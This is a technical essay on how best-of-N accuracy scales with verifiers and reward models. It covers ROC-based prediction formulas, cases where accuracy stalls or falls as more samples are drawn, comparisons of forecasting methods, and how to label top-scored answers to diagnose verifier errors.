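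The reward models evidently gave all the larger model's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong, and a higher threshold compensates for that. Such a shift wouldn't affect best-of-N with one generator, and neither would a judge's bonus for its own model family. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so the remedy is to add tests that catch the stronger model's mistakes.

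## Predicted and observed accuracy of real scored verifiers

Dorner and colleagues tested the exact formula with real scored verifiers on individual GSM8K questions. For each question, small Qwen3 and Llama models wrote 1,000 answers, and models from the same two families scored them. Dorner and colleagues used the scores and correctness labels to compute an ROC curve for each verifier, then integrated over that curve to predict accuracy for every N. They then simulated best-of-N by drawing repeatedly from the same 1,000 answers.

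The predictions matched the simulations closely. In one comparison, using a Llama-3.2-3B generator, they differed by less than one percentage point. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the simulation satisfies the formula's assumptions automatically. Random draws from a fixed pool are independent, and every answer keeps its score. The match confirms that the derivation is right and works with the coarse scores that judges give, but not that an ROC curve estimated from some answers predicts accuracy on new ones. Estimating the curve from 500 answers and simulating with the other 500 would have tested that.

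Dorner and colleagues don't report how many curves stalled or fell. A count wouldn't fairly estimate how often this happens, because they chose the first GSM8K questions that Qwen3-1.7B answered incorrectly, and those tend to be hard.

They also ran best-of-N and threshold selection on all of GSM8K and MATH-500, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. At the same average number of draws, threshold selection did better than best-of-N, but its advantage vanished as the number of draws grew. The proofs of both results cover only single questions, but the experiment suggests that the results also hold for benchmark averages. The test slightly disadvantaged threshold selection, because a question counted as wrong if no answer passed within 25 draws.

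### Why accuracy at small N says so little

On GSM8K, the two Qwen verifiers were equally accurate with few samples but differed noticeably with more. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a gap can grow to 100 percentage points. For any verifier whose accuracy approaches a limit below 100%, any sample count n, and any tolerance, there are two other verifiers whose accuracy stays within that tolerance of the first's up to n samples. With more samples, the accuracy of one eventually falls to zero and that of the other eventually reaches 100%.

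The proof changes only the very start of the ROC curve. Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time and the tolerance is one percentage point for up to 100 samples. The proof then only needs to change how right answers rank against the top-scoring one in 6,000 wrong answers. Moving the right answers in that score range to just below these wrong ones drives accuracy to zero as more samples are drawn, while moving them to just above drives it to 100%. Each sample has a one-in-10,000 chance of being one of these wrong answers, so 100 samples include one about 1% of the time. With 10,000 samples the chance is 63%, and the verifier that ranks these wrong answers higher is then right at most 37% of the time.

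With threshold selection, the altered verifiers can match the original's accuracy exactly up to a given average number of draws, because accuracy at a lenient threshold does not depend on how the verifier orders the answers above it. With best-of-N, they match only approximately, because even a few samples occasionally include one of the very highest-scored answers.

Knowing that the ROC curve is concave would rule out a decline, but it wouldn't reveal where accuracy levels off. Dorner and colleagues show that for a concave curve made of straight segments,

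accuracy with N samples = 1 − (1 − p) × sum over i of v_i × x_i^(N−1)

where p is the single-sample accuracy, the weights v_i are positive and add up to 1, and each x_i is at most 1. A term with x = 1 is an error that no amount of sampling removes. With p = 40%, one possible verifier has two equally weighted terms, with x = 1 and x = 0.5, and its accuracy levels off at 70%. Changing the 1 to 0.9999 gives another valid verifier. At 100 samples they are right 70.0% and 70.3% of the time, which no ordinary experiment could tell apart. At 10,000 samples they are right 70% and 89% of the time.

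These results cover only what can be inferred from the accuracies. The scores, which require no labels, can also help show whether accuracy could still fall as more samples are drawn. Suppose a judge gives full marks to 20% of a generator's answers to a question. With 20 samples, at least one answer has full marks 98.8% of the time, so best-of-20 already chooses almost entirely from the top band, and its accuracy is too close to the limit to fall much further. If a system instead averages five readings of each answer, as Dorner and colleagues did in some experiments, only answers with full marks on all five readings stay in the top band. Reaching that band may take many more samples, so a later decline can't be ruled out.

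### Forecasts from a few samples per question

Iyengar tested how accurate forecasts are in practice, which a worst-case theorem does not establish, on samples that the forecasting method had not seen. His method estimates the generator's and verifier's error rates, or the distribution of scores, from a small labelled pilot and puts these estimates into the exact formulas. He compared it with a power law, a smooth curve of fixed shape fitted to the pilot's accuracies without any model of the verifier. The table gives the average error of each forecast, in percentage points, over all sample counts beyond the pilot.

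| Selection method and data | Largest N | Exact formula | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass/fail verifier, MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Public tests, CodeContests | 8,192 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| Original tests, HumanEval | about 128 | 1.69 | 2.13 |
| Model's score above a threshold, SWE-Bench Verified | 16 | 2.74 | 6.70 |
| Highest score, SWE-Bench Verified | 16 | 3.28 | 1.58 |

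The formula predicted less accurately than the power law only where the system submitted the top-scored candidate. The formulas for pass/fail and top-score selection are equally exact, but they need different inputs. A pass/fail forecast depends on average acceptance rates, which every pilot sample helps to estimate, while a top-score forecast depends on the local precision of the highest scores. In the last row, the pilot had six attempts by a coding agent at each software issue. The scores that matter for best-of-16 are the top seventeenth for that issue, and six attempts include one of these only about 30% of the time. The method therefore has to use scores from other issues, where the same score can mean something different.

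Allowing each issue its own average score reduced the error from 4.5 points to 3.3. Another version, which made fewer assumptions about the shape of the score distribution, had an error of 20.3 points. At 16 samples, the best version of the formula and the power law overestimated accuracy by the same amount, a little over two points, so the power law's advantage came from smaller values of N.

A power law of this kind can only predict growth that slows down, so its success here doesn't show that fitting a curve can predict a decline. Accuracy in this experiment was higher with 16 attempts than with one. If it had started to fall at 12 attempts, then unlike the power law, the formula could have predicted the fall, given a good enough estimate of the top scores.

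A verifier that ranks answers well on one benchmark can rank them badly on another. Iyengar examined a score that combines many weaker verifiers, applied to answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest combined score was right 86–93% of the time with between 4 and 64 samples, while an answer chosen from those accepted by language-model judges was right about 81% of the time. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA, the top-scored answer was right only about 43% of the time. Accepting or rejecting each answer with a single call to one judge did better, at 46–49%, even though that method scored zero whenever the judge rejected every answer.

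On GPQA, accuracy was low but did not decline with N. Answers at the top of the combined ranking were less reliable than the average answer accepted by one judge. Testing this score only on mathematics would not have revealed the problem. Because it was already present at four samples, labelling the top-scored answer to a few hundred GPQA questions would have been enough to find it.

### Unfamiliar answers or badly formatted ones?

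In April 2026, Yu and colleagues measured a clear decline in accuracy with a real reward model, OASST. On GSM8K, accuracy fell nearly eight percentage points by 512 samples, a drop that chance can hardly explain if they used all 1,319 questions in the test set. On MATH-500, accuracy with OASST fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two small reward models from the newer Skywork series.

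Yu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to answers unfamiliar to the reward model, OASST, because accuracy held up when they subtracted a penalty for unusual answers. But they trained the network that measures unusualness on answers to GSM8K training questions written by the generator, Llama, as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. The penalty therefore measures how unusual an answer is for Llama, and an answer typical of Llama might still be unfamiliar to OASST.

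They also tried a more generic measure of novelty, which used a network with random weights instead of the reward model's internal features. With the best weighting, accuracy at 512 samples was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the penalty based on the reward model's features at the same weighting and 71.2% with no penalty. Either the random network detects unusual text poorly or unusualness alone isn't what makes the answers harmful, and this comparison can't show which.

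Some of the decline may also come from correct solutions that the grading program couldn't read. The prompt asked for the final number at the end of the answer, after a marker, and Yu and colleagues observe that the highly scored failures often didn't follow this format. They also write that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer, but some don't present it in the required form. The 500-token limit on GSM8K answers could add to this if the reward model's bias toward long explanations raises the scores of answers that are cut off before the final number.

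Formatting can't explain all of the verifier's errors. On a question about laundry, OASST gave the highest of 1,000 scores to a long solution that got 50 pounds instead of 100. On another question, it ranked a short, correct solution 976th. Formatting does look like the main problem on BIG-Bench Hard, where accuracy dropped to 1.7%. Many of those tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so random guessing in the right format would score far higher.

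A theorem in the same paper gives the unfamiliarity explanation only limited support. It assumes that answers have normally distributed features, only some of which affect true quality, and that the reward model's score also depends on the others. Penalising the irrelevant features improves selection by an amount that grows with the square root of log N. However, if the two kinds of features are uncorrelated, ordinary best-of-N still improves with N, only more slowly. This is the same effect as selecting answers whose normally distributed errors happen to raise their scores, and it doesn't produce the decline that Yu and colleagues observed.

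The results are good evidence that the harmful winners differ from the generator's usual answers. It is still unclear whether the reward model overrates them because they are unfamiliar. Regrading the winners at 512 samples with a program that accepts any clearly stated final answer would show how much of the fall in accuracy is due to formatting.

### Estimating the curve from one pool

The same set of samples can be reused to measure accuracy at different values of N. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers on both correct and incorrect solutions from a generator. To get a steadier estimate of best-of-64 accuracy than repeated random draws could give, they generated 128 solutions to each test problem, ranked them by score, and averaged the accuracy over every possible subset of 64. When no scores are tied, their formula weights each answer by the chance that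 it has the top score in a random subset, as the later method for image generators does.

The top-ranked answer in a pool of n has a weight of N/n, because it wins every subset that includes it and has an N/n chance of being in a random subset of N answers. The weights shrink quickly down the ranking. With 64 samples from a pool of 128, as in V-STaR, the top answer has half of the total weight and the top five have 97%, so the remaining 123 labels barely affect the estimate.

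The next table shows how the estimate for one question depends on N when the pool has 1,000 answers. The last column gives the estimate's standard error if each of the highly ranked answers has a 50% chance of being right.

| Samples | Weight of the top-ranked answer | Answers with 95% of the weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | top 258 | 4 points |
| 100 | 10% | top 29 | 11 points |
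| 500 | 50% | top 5 | 29 points |
| 1,000 | 100% | top 1 | 50 points |

At the right-hand end of the curve, only a handful of labels from a thousand samples have much effect on the estimate. The curve can still look smooth there, because neighbouring values of N share nearly all the same top-ranked answers. If the best-scored answer happens to be wrong, the estimate bends down towards zero whatever the verifier's precision among top-scored answers, and if it is right, the estimate ends at 100%.

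Averaging over a benchmark's questions removes most of the noise in measured accuracy. With 1,319 questions, even one useful label per question gives a standard error of at most 1.4 points. The average curve can therefore be reliable at sample counts where the curve for any single question is almost pure noise. Showing that accuracy falls on a benchmark is thus much easier than finding which questions it falls on.

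To estimate best-of-100 accuracy from 1,000 answers, a researcher can score all of them automatically and check only the 29 highest-scored by hand, because those carry 95% of the weight in the estimate. A random sample of 29 answers would include, on average, fewer than one of those top 29.

### Labels that would separate the causes

Labeling the top-scored answers right or wrong can show that accuracy falls but not why, because heavy-tailed errors, shared mistakes and rare convincing errors can all produce the same curve. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would also need to record which mistake each wrong answer makes and count how often the generator makes it in the whole pool.

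In a pool of 10,000 answers to one question, a mistake with a 10% probability appears about 1,000 times, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 appears about ten times. If a common mistake fills the top ranks, the generator and verifier share a mistake in the sense that matters for best-of-N: the generator tends to write it and the verifier overrates it. If the verifier is a language-model judge, another check is to ask it to solve the question. A judge that reaches the same wrong answer probably has the same misconception, while one that solves the question correctly was misled by how the answer was written.

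A rare convincing error would instead show up as a particular mistake that the generator seldom makes but the verifier scores highest. The answers scored just below it would be mostly right.

If the scoring errors had a broad tail, the wrong answers at the top would have little in common, and the share of right answers would decline gradually over several bands of scores. Labeling answers further down the ranking would then help to show whether wrong answers have more widely spread scores than right ones. Independent errors with the same distribution for right and wrong answers can't bring accuracy below that of a single sample, so if accuracy ended up below that level, they couldn't be the only cause.

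Scoring the top answers again would identify high scores that came from a judge's randomness, since those scores will usually be lower the second time. The labels should also separate wrong answers from correct ones that are badly formatted or cut off, since a better grading program would grade the latter correctly without any change to the verifier.

This takes many samples but a manageable number of labels. Estimating the precision of a band to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 100 labelled answers. If the band is the top 1% of scores, the pool has to contain 10,000 answers to the question. Brown and colleagues have already released 10,000 answers to each of 128 MATH problems, and their correctness is known. What remains is to run a scored verifier over them and sort the mistakes among the top-scored answers.
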